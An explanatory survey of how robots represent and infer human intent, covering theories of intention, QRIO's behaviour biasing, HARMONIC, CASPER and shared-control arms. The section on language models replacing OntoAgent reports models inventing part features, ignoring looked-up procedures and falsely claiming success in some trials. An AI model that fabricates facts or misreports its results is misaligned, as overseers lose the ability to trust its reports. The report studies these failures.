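Blount assumes that an agent such as Bob makes correct observations and normally sees every relevant action by others. Gomez and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their robot gets unreliable sensor readings and has to infer what people have done from what it finds. They also remove nested activities, which someone would have to write in advance. To save computation, they separate diagnosis from planning, so the program first selects an explanation of what has happened so far and then makes a plan.

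The robot diagnoses unexpected observations using default knowledge, such as that books are usually in the library. When it finds a book somewhere else, it first assumes that this book was an exception to the default. It assumes that someone moved the book only if an exception does not explain the observation. The designers chose this order, which seems sensible for an office, but a robot in a nursery might do better with the reverse.

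The program then predicts the results of the remaining steps of the activity. If it predicts that the goal will be true at some later step, the next action in the plan is an intended action. If not, the program labels the activity "futile", and the next intended action is to stop it.

Checking every observation against the plan would take too long in a busy building, so Gomez, Sridharan and Riley add relevance as a third principle in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot considers only observations that bear on its current action or its goal.

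### Two resolutions

The robot has two descriptions of the same building. The coarse one includes four rooms in a row (two offices, a kitchen and a library), objects such as books and cups, and actions such as "move to the library". The fine one divides each room into grid cells and each cup into a base and a handle. Rules link the two descriptions. For example, an object in a cell is also in the room that contains the cell, and a robot that has gripped a cup's handle is holding the cup.

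The software plans first in the coarse description, the only one with axioms about commitment. To carry out a coarse action, it "zooms" to the part of the fine description that concerns that action or the overall goal. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and has to take a textbook from office 1 to the library. Its first coarse action is to move to office 1. The zoomed description contains the robot, the textbook, and the cells of the kitchen and office 1, but leaves out the cups and all the rules about them.

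The model includes the textbook only because the goal mentions it, since the robot could walk to office 1 without considering any book. An earlier version of zooming used only the action and would have left the textbook out. Unlike in 3T, the goal affects the lower level here, but only as a list of things to include in the model.

A second round of logical planning turns the coarse action into concrete ones, such as moving to a particular cell or testing whether an object is there. Standard robotics algorithms carry these out, using probabilities to handle errors in sensing and movement. One of them tracks many guesses about the robot's position at once. When an outcome is probable enough, the software records it as certain and passes a coarse version back to the higher level, so "the book is in cell 14" becomes "the book is in the library". The software can therefore record a probable but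 false outcome as certain. Gomez and colleagues accept this risk because the program can withdraw the conclusion after a later observation.

### A book that someone moves

One scenario shows what the extra reasoning is for. The robot is in the kitchen holding book 1, and it believes book 2 is also in the kitchen. Someone gives it the goal of having both books in the library. The plan has six steps: move to the library, put book 1 down, return to the kitchen, pick up book 2, move to the library and put book 2 down. During the second trip, someone takes book 1 out of the library.

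| Event | Robot with the theory of intentions | Planner without it |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the goal | Makes the six-step plan and starts it as an activity | Makes the same plan |
| The robot delivers book 1 | Records that two steps are complete | Checks that each step worked |
| Someone removes book 1 while the robot is away | No change, because it has not seen this | No change |
| The robot delivers book 2, and book 1 is missing | Finds that the goal is false, explains the loss, makes a new plan and looks for book 1 | Finds that the last step worked and stops |

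The robot itself had put book 1 in the library, so an exception to a default cannot explain why the book is missing, and the program has to assume that someone moved it. The planner without the theory stops because every step succeeded. It treats completing its steps as achieving the goal and never checks whether the goal is still true.

In a trial with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the goal was to have a cup and a bottle in the library. While the robot was taking the bottle there, someone moved the cup to the library. When the robot used the theory, it saw the cup as it delivered the bottle and stopped because the goal had been met. Without the theory, it went back to the office for the cup and only then found that it was gone.

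### What the theory of intentions cost and gained

Gomez and colleagues ran about 800 paired simulation trials in each of five scenarios. Each pair tested the robot with the theory and a baseline under the same starting conditions and unexpected changes. The baseline was a logical planner that monitored only the effects of its current action. These trials used only the coarse description and left out errors in sensing and movement. The robot with the theory reached its goal in every trial. The table gives the baseline's results, with times as multiples of those for the robot with the theory.

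| Scenario | Baseline reached the goal | Planning time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected happens | 100% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| The goal comes true early | 100% | 1.08 | 5.10 |
| An object is missing from its expected place | 72% | 0.34 | 1.07 |
| An object turns up somewhere else before the robot fetches it | 73% | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| A delivered object disappears | 0% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

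The baseline's times in the last row are low because it stopped early with the job unfinished. The first row is more surprising. Bratman and colleagues saw commitments as a way to save thinking, yet the baseline, which has no commitments, needed less than half the planning time. The robot with the theory has to check at every step that its activity can still succeed. It mostly saves movement. Across the trials in which both robots succeeded, the baseline took 23% longer in total, although it spent only half as long planning.

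The size of that saving depends on the setup. The experimenters assigned fixed durations to simulated actions, such as 15 units for moving to the next room and 5 for picking something up. A faster robot would gain less from avoiding a wasted trip. The mix of scenarios also matters, since the baseline could not succeed in the last one.

The baseline is also rather weak. A check on the whole goal, like the one in 3T's "succeed" clauses, would have detected the missing book. Gomez and colleagues did not compare the theory with a planner that simply monitored its goal, which would have shown how much the mental actions themselves contribute. They also left out the original Texas Tech theory, because it needs far more computation and cannot handle incomplete knowledge.

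The evidence for zooming is stronger. The team tested it at eight levels of difficulty, from one object in two rooms to 24 objects in five rooms. The robot completed every trial with zooming. Without it, the robot completed every trial at the two easiest levels, 65% at the third and none at the other five. At the third level, which had only three objects and four rooms of four cells each, reasoning in the fine description took 55 times as long without zooming, even among successful trials.

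Zooming limits the extra reasoning time caused by irrelevant objects better than that caused by a more detailed map. Doubling the objects from 12 to 24 hardly changed the reasoning time. Going from 12 to 16 cells per room made fine reasoning take about 70% longer, presumably because the robot still has to plan through the cells of every room it crosses.

The team then tried the full system on two robots, with about 50 trials on each. Baxter, a robot with arms, moved blocks and other objects between zones on a table. The TurtleBot had no arm, so it asked a person to pick things up and put them down. With the theory of intentions and zooming, both robots reached the goal in every trial. Without the theory, success fell to about 60%, and reaching the goal took two to three times as long, especially when something unexpected happened. In one Baxter trial, someone moved a block that the robot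 had already delivered. With the theory, Baxter saw the change while passing over the table and made a new plan, but without it, Baxter continued and did not detect that the goal was no longer met.

### The goal arrives already written

For this to work, someone first has to describe the rooms, objects, defaults, and the conditions and effects of every action. Gomez and colleagues criticize earlier theories of intention for requiring such knowledge, which they say is difficult to encode for robots. Their own method moved from an office to a tabletop without changes to its architecture, but people still had to supply the facts about each setting.

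The goal has the same form. A person or another program selects a fact such as "book 1 is in the library", and the robot tries to make it true. Nobody gives it a broad request such as "tidy the office". A trial in these experiments succeeds if the selected fact becomes true, on the assumption that the person wanted exactly that.

The robot's persistence can work against the people around it. Suppose a colleague takes book 1 from the library because she needs it for the afternoon. The robot's software does not model her aims. It uses her action only to explain why the book is missing, and then the robot sets off to bring it back. If she kept taking the book, a human assistant would probably ask her about it, but the robot will keep fetching it until someone abandons the goal.

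The robot has no way to object to a goal either. In Blount's axioms, a main goal ends only when it comes true or someone abandons it, whereas Zheng's value layer could reject or suspend a request. The relevance rule can also cause the model to omit a fact that matters to the person but appears in neither the action nor the goal. For example, the robot will take a full cup on top of book 1 into account only if someone has written a rule that connects the cup to the book.

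The explicit form lets a person abandon one goal and select another, and the change affects the robot's next decision. The software also records which actions the robot attempted and which it believes happened, so an engineer can trace why the robot went back for a book.

### Combining logic with learning

Mohan Sridharan, one of the three designers, has since argued in *Back to the Future of Integrated Robot Systems* (2025) for keeping this kind of structure and adding learned components to it. He says that deep networks need a lot of data and computing power, are hard to inspect, and may decide arbitrarily in situations unlike their training. He would use them as tools within an architecture based on older principles, such as refinement, the formal link between coarse and fine descriptions. He also recommends simple decision rules that deliberately ignore some information, and learning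 only when the robot needs it.

Sridharan's examples partly address the complaint about hand-written knowledge. In one system, a robot uses logic to judge whether a stack of objects is stable or whether one object hides another. It trains a deep network only on the cases logic cannot settle, and derives new axioms from those cases. Sridharan reports that this performed as well as or better than deep networks alone, with orders of magnitude fewer training examples. Another system learned to predict its teammates' actions from about 5,000 examples, while comparable methods used about a million.

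A third system deals more directly with human intent, using a language model to predict which tasks a person is likely to assign next. The agent helps the person with a series of tasks in a simulated or real home, and a conventional planner works towards the current and predicted tasks together. According to Sridharan, this was substantially more accurate and efficient than relying on a language model alone or planning for one task at a time. He cites it partly to dispute the claim that language models can plan by themselves, which many language-model planners are based on.

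All the tests he cites date from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how his designs compare with the learned systems of 2026. The household system also does not answer the harder half of the objection. Predicting that someone will ask for breakfast after coffee saves time, but the planner still needs a definition of when breakfast is ready.

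## QRIO and HARMONIC: passing intent from planning to fast control

A planner that takes seconds to choose an action has to direct controllers that react in fractions of a second. The logic-based robots that fetched books sent their controllers one action at a time. An experimental system for Sony's humanoid QRIO sent a weaker signal, a number that made a behaviour more or less likely to run. HARMONIC, a robot architecture published in 2024, sends explicit commands from a planning layer that keeps a formal record of what people meant.

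### Behaviours that compete

Sony built QRIO to entertain people. *Biasing Behavioral Activation with Intent*, a 2006 technical report by Ulam and Arkin, imagines such a robot delivering a newspaper. If someone tries to get its attention on the way, it should stop and interact unless the errand is very important, because a robot that only executed its plan would lose its personality whenever it had work to do.

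In QRIO's existing software, behaviours such as dancing, kicking and greeting already competed to run. In each cycle, most behaviours calculated an activation level. The software ran the behaviour with the highest level among those whose resources, such as an arm, were free. It then repeated the choice with the remaining resources, so behaviours that didn't conflict could run together.

The activation level B of a behaviour is

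B = βM + (1 − β)R

M comes from the robot's internal drives, such as those for rest, activity and interaction. The further a drive is outside its normal range, the more it counts. R comes from what the robot perceives, so seeing a face raises the activation of social behaviours even when the drive for interaction is satisfied. The weight β sets the balance between the two. Ulam and Arkin give R as

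R = αΔS + (1 − α)(S + ΔS)

where S is the robot's current satisfaction and ΔS is the change it expects if the behaviour runs. This simplifies to ΔS + (1 − α)S, so α only determines how much the current satisfaction counts. Neither formula has a term for anything a person has asked for.

### The intentional bus

Ulam and Arkin add that term with a component they call the intentional bus, which connects the planning software to the behaviours. The planning software names a behaviour and a magnitude m. The bus then calculates a bias

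b = m × (sum of all activation levels) / 100

and the behaviour adds b to its own activation. A magnitude above 100 makes the behaviour certain to run, and a negative one inhibits it. The bus recalculates b whenever activation levels change, so a distraction that excites one behaviour also strengthens the bias towards the planned one. Subsumption let a higher layer replace a lower layer's input, but here the planned behaviour still has to win the competition.

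The idea comes from Norman and Shallice, two psychologists who wanted to explain slips in routine activity. In their model, a supervisory system excites or inhibits habitual actions but never starts them directly.

The magnitude lets the robot treat two similar requests differently. If its owner has lost a valuable ring, QRIO should search the room instead of chatting about the weather. If the owner has dropped some coins, the robot can look for them when it has nothing more important to do. A negative magnitude would make QRIO unlikely to talk during a film, but it could still pass on something important.

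In this example with invented numbers, QRIO is approaching a ball under a plan with m = 50, and three behaviours are competing for its legs when there is a loud bang. The sum is of the activation levels before any bias.

| | Before the bang | During the bang |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the ball, without bias | 10 | 10 |
| Dance | 15 | 15 |
| Turn towards the noise | 5 | 80 |
| Sum | 30 | 105 |
| Bias on approaching | 15 | 52.5 |
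| Approach the ball, with bias | 25 | 62.5 |
| Behaviour that runs | Approach | Turn |

The bias more than triples, but the reflex still has the highest level. Once the noise fades, approaching has the highest level again, and QRIO continues without a new command from the planner.

Ulam and Arkin describe magnitudes from 0 to 100 as a "slight influence", which is misleading near the top of the range. In this example, turning towards the noise needs an activation above 45 to interrupt the plan when m is 50, above 115 when m is 75, and above 325 when m is 90. At 100, no noise is loud enough to interrupt it. Raising m from 75 to 90 therefore makes the robot much harder to interrupt, though an engineer may think of it as a small adjustment.

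### Carrying out a plan through biases

The planner produces a sequence of steps, which another program converts into plan items. Each item specifies when it applies, which behaviour to bias, what object the behaviour concerns and how large the magnitude should be. The plan for playing soccer has three items:

1. If the pink ball is not in short-term memory, bias searching for it.
2. Once the search is complete and the ball is present, bias approaching it.
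3. Once the approach is complete, bias kicking it.

An executor on the robot finds the items whose conditions hold, specifies which object each behaviour should use, and requests the bias from the bus. When the bus signals that a behaviour has finished, the executor sets that behaviour's bias to zero and marks the item as complete.

The magnitude also sets the priority between plans. If two plans need the "approach" behaviour for different objects, the plan with the larger magnitude gets it. These magnitudes come from stored numbers for how much the user and the robot prefer each task. The behaviours therefore receive the owner's wish as an object and a magnitude. The software can represent the ring's importance with a magnitude of 101, but that number doesn't record that the ring was valuable or who said so.

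A plan that QRIO repeats often, such as fetching the newspaper each morning, can become a routine. *From Deliberative to Routine Behaviors* (2006), by Chernova and Arkin, describes how QRIO learns these routines during normal operation, without a separate training stage or user guidance. When the lower layer signals that it has learned a routine, the executor stops biasing each step and sends a single bias to the first behaviour. The bus resets that bias to zero at the next time step. Each behaviour in the routine then raises the activation of the one after it.

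The planner monitors the first few runs and then stops supervising the routine. This frees it for other work, but it can no longer stop the plan in the usual way, because there is no continuing bias to cancel. If the owner says halfway through that she already has the newspaper, the planner would have to inhibit the remaining behaviours or promote a rival behaviour.

### Two games of soccer

Ulam and Arkin tested the soccer plan on the real robot with two magnitudes. In both trials, a person called out to QRIO while it was approaching the pink ball and then showed it a green ball. The green ball was the trigger for a greeting, in which QRIO stops, waves and sits down for a few moments.

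With a magnitude of 101, the greeting's activation rose sharply, but the bus increased the bias on approaching, and QRIO went on to kick the ball. With a magnitude of 75, QRIO greeted the person first, then sat down, got up again and finished the plan.

Two trials provide little evidence. The first result follows from the formula, so it mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. The second is more useful because it shows a physical robot dropping a plan and resuming it without replanning. The biases were meant to make the robot's behaviour more natural, but neither trial measured whether people found it so. The trials also didn't test inhibition or a learned routine.

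### What passes between HARMONIC's layers

In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) put most of their effort into the upper, strategic layer. It runs OntoAgent, a program that reasons over knowledge people have written down. An earlier paper, *HARMONIC* (2024), reports that this knowledge covered 9,000 concepts and about 25,000 meanings of English words and phrases. A tactical layer handles sensing and movement.

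The tactical layer sends processed speech and camera data, along with the robot's own state, up to OntoAgent. OntoAgent turns these into meaning representations, which are structured records built from its concepts. In the main demonstration, a ship's mechanic named Daniel tells the robot that the engine is overheating. The record identifies the speaker, the listener, the problem and the particular engine in the room.

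Although Daniel has not asked for anything, OntoAgent infers that he wants the engine fixed and adds a diagnostic goal to its agenda. It draws on stored knowledge that overheating is a sign of malfunction, that fixing a problem requires diagnosing it first, and that an assistant helps with diagnosis. The book-fetching robots needed someone to select a goal for them, so this is a step towards representing what a person wants. But each part of the inference depends on knowledge that someone thought to supply.

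The strategic layer passes down commands with a few parameters, such as SEARCH(stores-zone, thermostat). The tactical layer carries them out with a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of behaviours that the controller checks in a fixed order. Collision avoidance comes first, followed by the robot's own needs, then commands from the strategic layer, and finally fallback behaviours such as random exploration. The reason for the search, Daniel's overheating engine, is not part of the command and stays in the strategic layer, much as it did in 3T.

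### Asking before fetching, and explaining afterwards

OntoAgent finds two possible causes for the overheating, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat, and gives each a value of 0.5. The maintenance log shows that the thermostat is old, so Daniel tells the robot to fetch a new one. Before the robot moves, OntoAgent checks the fetching plan's requirements against its stored knowledge. It has no description of the new thermostat, so it asks Daniel to describe it. The robot then searches the stores, picks up the part and brings it back. Oruganti and colleagues ran this scenario with a ground vehicle on a simulated ship and with a real robot arm on a table.

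In the second demonstration, a ground vehicle and a drone search a simulated apartment for a man's lost keys. The vehicle leads the search. It asks the man where he last saw the keys and what they look like, prioritizes the entryway and tells the drone to start searching. When the vehicle finds the keys, it checks them against his description, then notifies the drone and the man in separate messages worded for each.

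A screen shows human teammates the robot's agenda, the objects it has recognised and a running account of its reasoning in English. The account comes from the same records that OntoAgent uses to make decisions, rather than being made up afterwards. If the robot identifies the thermostat as a possible cause of overheating, an engineer can find the entry that links the two and correct it if it is wrong.

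*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper about a similar search, says that its robots explain their decisions clearly. In the ship dialogue, however, Daniel never asks the robot why it did something. The 2025 paper also claims that people can trace every decision down to individual motor commands. This seems too strong, because the tactical layer can use learned policies, whose weights don't contain a chain of reasons. For those skills, the readable explanation would end at the command sent to the tactical layer.

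The demonstrations tested reasoning more than perception, because the robot got the objects' features from coded labels on them. The 2025 evaluation by Oruganti and colleagues was purely qualitative and included no success rates. They said few existing systems were similar enough for a controlled comparison.

### Language models in place of OntoAgent

In March 2026, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues reported a controlled comparison in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*. They replaced OntoAgent with each of six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and left the tactical layer unchanged. Each model attempted the ship scenario five times using only its own knowledge and five times with a tool for looking up OntoAgent's procedures in plain English, for a total of 60 trials.

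| Measure | OntoAgent | Models, own knowledge | Models, with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the part's features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Chose SEARCH | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

The choice of SEARCH is most relevant to what a slow planner should delegate. With SEARCH, the tactical layer drives the robot, looks for the object and stops when it detects it. WAYPOINT only drives the robot along a stored path, so the planner has to watch the incoming data and send a STOP command when the object appears. By then the robot has driven past it. Models failed to recover in all 15 trials in which they did not choose SEARCH. They repeated the same behaviour in seven of these trials and falsely claimed success in four.

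Oruganti and colleagues attribute these failures to how language models reason, not to latency. Their evidence on WAYPOINT suggests that latency is at least part of the problem, since a STOP command from any planner could arrive too late. A command that includes its own stopping condition works whether or not the planner is a language model.

The comparison's design also favours OntoAgent, because its own behaviour in this scenario served as the standard of correctness and people had written its procedures for this kind of task. For example, proposing causes before reading the maintenance log counted as better diagnosis, though a mechanic might reasonably read the log first. All 30 trials without the procedures involved premature action, but the task was still completed in 47% of them. The missing check would probably matter more in a storeroom full of similar parts.

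Instructions did not reliably change what the models did, which is the result that counts most against them. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the diagnostic procedure in all five trials with the tool but never followed it. Across the six models, the procedures raised the share of trials in which models expressed uncertainty from 43% to 93%, but the number of invented facts stayed about the same. Oruganti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one scenario, with five trials per model and condition. Newer models may also behave differently.

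### Biasing compared with commanding

QRIO changes its behaviour only when a different activation level becomes the highest, so a small error in the bias, such as setting m at 70 when 75 would have been better, usually doesn't affect what it does. If the planner sends no bias, the robot falls back on its drives. A HARMONIC robot, by contrast, will search for the wrong thing if its SEARCH command contains the wrong object. However, QRIO's bus keeps applying a stored magnitude until the executor cancels it, so a crashed executor could leave the robot favouring a task that it has already finished.

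QRIO's actions are harder to explain. If it walks to the ball, the cause may have been the plan, its drive for activity or the sight of the ball, since all of these contribute to one total. The bus stores each behaviour's bias and activation level, so an engineer with a log could subtract the bias and see whether the robot would have walked there anyway. That calculation shows whether the plan made the difference, but not whose wish was behind the plan. HARMONIC can connect a SEARCH command to the plan, the goal and Daniel's request. Systems that pass learned vectors from a slow network to a fast one provide neither a named command nor a number with a known meaning.

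Biases also suit preferences better than prohibitions. A negative magnitude works well for "Try not to talk during the film", because the owner would still want the robot to warn them of a fire. It is a poor fit for "Don't throw away the passport", because the robot should keep the passport however strongly it is biased toward tidying. HARMONIC's fixed order is safer for such limits, since collision avoidance comes before every command, however important the errand. But the order protects only what someone has put into the tree, so the passport would need its own rule there.

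HARMONIC's readable records depend on dictionaries and concept networks that people build by hand. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues call this labor the "knowledge bottleneck" in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*. They are trying to reduce it by having language models work with OntoAgent's language interpreter and 1,780 validated meaning representations. Using a language model as the planner did not remove the manual work in the 2026 study, because writing the plain-English procedures took about as much effort and expertise as adding knowledge to OntoAgent.

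QRIO needed hand-written knowledge too, since its planner relied on descriptions of what each behaviour does and numbers for how much people care about each task. The work of writing this knowledge therefore comes mostly from the planner, not from the choice between biases and commands. A designer could keep QRIO's biases and make them easier to trace by labelling each one with the names of the goal and the person who asked for it.

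## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

HARMONIC inferred from something Daniel said that he wanted his engine fixed. Someone making lunch or reaching for a cup may say nothing, so a robot helping them can only infer what they want from their movements. *CASPER* (Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2022) describes software that watches a person in a kitchen, recognises which meal they are having and takes over part of the work.

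### CASPER's plan tree

CASPER stores each goal as a tree, with the goal at the top, followed by sub-goals, actions and movements. In the tree for lunch, the person fetches a canned meal, heats it on the hobs, eats it from a plate and washes the plate. Each of these actions consists of movements such as picking something up and putting it down.

To recognise a goal, the software reads the tree upwards:

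1. It reduces the camera data to rough spatial relations, such as whether the person is near an object, approaching it or holding something.
2. It estimates which object the person is attending to. Nearness and approach raise an object's score, and facing away lowers it. The runner-up becomes the likely destination.
3. It classifies the current movement as standing still, walking, carrying, picking up or putting down.
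4. It matches the sequence of movements to an action. Handling an object at the sink looks much like handling one at the hobs, so the destination decides between washing and cooking.
5. It compares the actions so far with every stored plan and scores each goal.

The score of a goal is

s = observed × (1 − missed)

where "observed" is the part of the plan that the robot has seen, and "missed" is the part that should already have happened but that it did not see. The software divides each score by the total, so that the results work as probabilities. The winner is the goal that explains the actions with the fewest gaps, and the robot can still recognise lunch if it was looking away when the person fetched the can.

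To choose how the robot will help, the software reads down the winning tree, lists the remaining steps, and finds the longest run of them that the robot can do itself. A knowledge base records what each agent and object can do, such as that the robot can wash a plate but can't eat the meal. The robot then waits for the person to reach its part of the plan. In the tests, the robot let the person finish eating, then planned to take the plate to the sink and wash it.

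Using one tree both to recognise a goal and to choose how to help saves work, because each goal already comes with a list of things to do. But the robot can help only in ways the plan's author foresaw, so someone who likes to wash up alone would have to stop it from helping.

In a 2022 experiment, a simulated TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms, watched a simulated human have breakfast, lunch or a drink, five times each. It identified the right goal in all 15 trials, after an average of 42 seconds for breakfast, 54 for the drink and 82 for lunch. It needed to see only one action to identify breakfast or the drink.

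That perfect score is less impressive because the first object the simulated human picked up largely identified the goal. Each of the three goals began with a different object (biscuits, a water bottle or a can), and the knowledge base discarded goals that did not fit the object. The human also never did anything outside the three plans. Vinanzi and Cangelosi call the goals fairly simple and acknowledge that people have to choose the objects and write the plans and the knowledge base.

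### Two cups and Bayes' rule

A joystick controls fewer directions of movement than a robot arm has, which makes direct steering slow and some grasps impossible. In shared control, the person and the software both steer the arm. The person needs help long before the reach is complete, so the software has to predict the goal early and then determine how much to act on that prediction.

The system keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it with Bayes' rule as the person moves. The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the latest movement would be if that were the person's goal.

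Suppose two cups stand on a table, and the software begins with a probability of 0.5 for each. The person nudges the joystick in a way that is four times likelier if they want cup A than if they want cup B. The probability of A becomes

(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

A second movement of the same kind gives

(0.8 × 4) / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.94

The factor of four has to come from a model of how people move. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) assume that a person roughly minimises some cost, such as path length, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. In their simplified version, the software adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest cost of reaching a goal from there. It then subtracts the lowest cost of reaching that goal from the start, which gives the size of the detour. If the detour is 1.39 cost units larger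 for cup B than for cup A, then A is about four times as likely, because e^1.39 is about 4.

A cruder method picks whichever object is nearest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa tested both methods on recorded movements, and the one that accounted for the starting point identified the right object for much more of each reach. The comparison put the cruder method at a disadvantage because the target was always the farther object, but it still did worse after they added almost 50 percentage points to its success rate to compensate.

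The robot's own help can also corrupt the estimate. If the software counted the arm's actual motion as evidence, then once the robot started moving the arm towards cup A, that movement would raise the estimated probability that the person wants A. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) prevents this by counting only the person's joystick input.

### Blending two commands

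Dragan and Srinivasa turn the guess into assistance with a method they call policy blending:

robot action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the next position that the person's input specifies. P is the next position that the software would choose to reach the most likely goal. The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the software has full control. When α is 0.25, the arm moves to a point a quarter of the way from U to P.

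α should rise with the software's confidence. One option is to use the probability of the likeliest goal, so that help grows as cup A goes from 0.5 to 0.94. In their user study, Dragan and Srinivasa based confidence on distance instead, so it rose as the hand approached the predicted object. A "timid" setting increased α up to a limit and never took full control, while an "aggressive" one took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

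Eight students used their own body movements to steer a robot arm and grasp one of two objects. The experimenters controlled whether the robot predicted the correct object. They made it right by giving it the goal, and wrong by having it predict the nearest object and assigning the student the other one. Tasks took 28 seconds on average across all conditions, and a wrong prediction added about 30 seconds.

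Aggressive help was 19 seconds slower overall, but the robot was wrong in half of the tasks by design. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure is only a rough guide because the study had eight participants.

The students mostly preferred whichever kind of help was faster. But when the task was easy and the robot guessed correctly, opinion was split. Some preferred timid help, although it took slightly longer, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they had lost control, since it matched what they meant to do. When the robot set off for the wrong object, students quickly pushed the other way, which lowered the software's confidence and gave control back to them. A person using shared control can therefore correct the robot's reading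 of their intent during a movement, without speaking or using a menu.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending works from the likeliest goal, and with the cups at 0.5 each there isn't one. Javdani and colleagues therefore use all the probabilities at once. They treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning model in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's goal. The software looks for the action with the lowest value of

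Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g is the estimated cost of reaching g if the arm is at x, the person's input is u and the robot now takes action a. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the person's command.

Suppose both cups are in front of the hand, A to the left and B to the right. Moving forward brings the hand one unit closer to both cups. Moving left brings it one unit closer to A and one unit farther from B.

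| Probability of cup A | Expected gain from moving forward | Expected gain from moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.94 | 1 | 0.88 |

The robot can help with the forward part of the reach before it has any evidence of which cup the person wants. It helps more with the leftward part as the difference between the cups' probabilities grows.

An exact solution would have to consider everything the software might learn later, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization is a shortcut that assumes the true goal will become known at the next moment. The robot therefore never moves or asks a question just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage because the person is already giving input constantly and would probably find questions frustrating.

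In a study comparing hindsight optimization with blending, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. Hindsight optimization was faster and needed less joystick input, and both differences were statistically significant.

The participants noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimization, yet they tended to prefer blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), though with so few people this tendency was not statistically significant. One participant, who had become faster with practice, still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

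Part of the reason may be that with hindsight optimization the arm began to help from its starting position and moved even when nobody touched the joysticks, while blending gave no help until the hand was near an object. People who liked hindsight optimization let the arm do most of the work and corrected it now and then, but those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm. In such cases it had the right goal, but the pushing suggests that it was taking a route they would not have chosen.

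The method did well again in a feeding task, according to *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020). People who need a robot's help to eat may weigh control and speed differently from roboticists picking up a canteen. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that the amount of help should depend on both the particular user and the robot's confidence. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let people, some of them with spinal cord injuries, say how they wanted to change the rule for sharing control. Letting users request changes seems a better answer to the complaints than more accurate prediction, which would not stop an arm from taking over.

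### Matching intentions across robot bodies

Inferring a goal is also useful when one robot learns from another. A robot on wheels can't copy the joint movements of a robot with legs, but it may be able to achieve the same goal. *Cross-Robot Behavior Adaptation through Intention Alignment* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) presents a method called Intention-Aligned Imitation Learning.

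The method relies on short, plain-language descriptions of what each recorded motion is meant to achieve. A network learns to turn motions and descriptions into lists of numbers, so that motions with the same purpose end up close together, whichever robot made them. Chen and colleagues call the result a shared intention space. When a robot sees a demonstration, it looks for the closest match among its existing behaviours. Miller explains in *Robots learn by imitating other robots* that the robot retrieves a behaviour it learned earlier rather than working out new movements.

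One task was to monitor a coloured box, blue in one case and red in another. The position of the demonstrator's joints hardly matters for a task like this. The learner needs to know which box to watch, and can then watch it in whatever way suits its own body.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on seven different physical robots, which worked together on multi-step tasks in 30 scenarios. They report that behaviour transferred across different bodies, kinds of motion and task arrangements. The method could also divide work within a mixed team according to what each robot could do. These counts show that the method applies widely, but they do not measure how often a robot retrieves the wrong behaviour.

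The demonstrators were robots, so the "intention" they pass to the learner is a commitment, not human intent. A person has usually decided beforehand what the demonstrating robot should do and why. The descriptions make the transfer fairly easy to inspect because an engineer can read which purpose the learner matched.

### Guessing the goals of people in smart glasses

An assistant built into glasses has a harder inference to make than a robot arm choosing among a few objects on a table, because it follows its wearer through the kitchen, the office and the gym, where the possible goals are open-ended. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) counts such devices as embodied AI because they share the wearer's view and help the wearer act. It reports a test of how well vision-language models, which take in images and text, infer a wearer's goal. On multiple-choice questions,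 people chose the right goal 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to name a goal without options, only 55% of their answers were relevant.

Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 short scripts, each with a goal attached, to build the test in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. They had 348 participants act out the scripts while wearing camera glasses, which produced 3,477 recordings totalling 29 hours. In one script, the wearer drops something in a recycling bin with another object still in front of them, and the goal is to look up whether that object can go in too.

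Video is often not enough to infer a person's goal, because some goals depend on what people said, on a calendar entry or message, or on what the wearer did on earlier days. For example, a model may have to recall that the wearer likes a guided stretching routine after exercise and recognize that today's exercise was on an elliptical trainer, not a run. The models also received a lot of irrelevant information, but it did little harm to their results.

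The multiple-choice questions offered the true goal and three goals from other scripts. In the open version, another language model judged the answers and could accept a reasonable goal that differed from the script. The open task was still much harder, partly because random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions and close to nothing on the open ones. But a real assistant works without options, so 55% is the better guide to how it would perform. Veerabadran and colleagues consider that score far from practically useful.

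The human score also needs some caution, because it comes from 586 recordings on which annotators agreed closely, and these may have been clearer than the rest. The participants were also acting from a script, which probably made their goals plainer than they would be in everyday life at home. The best-known model in the test, GPT-4.1, is from early 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

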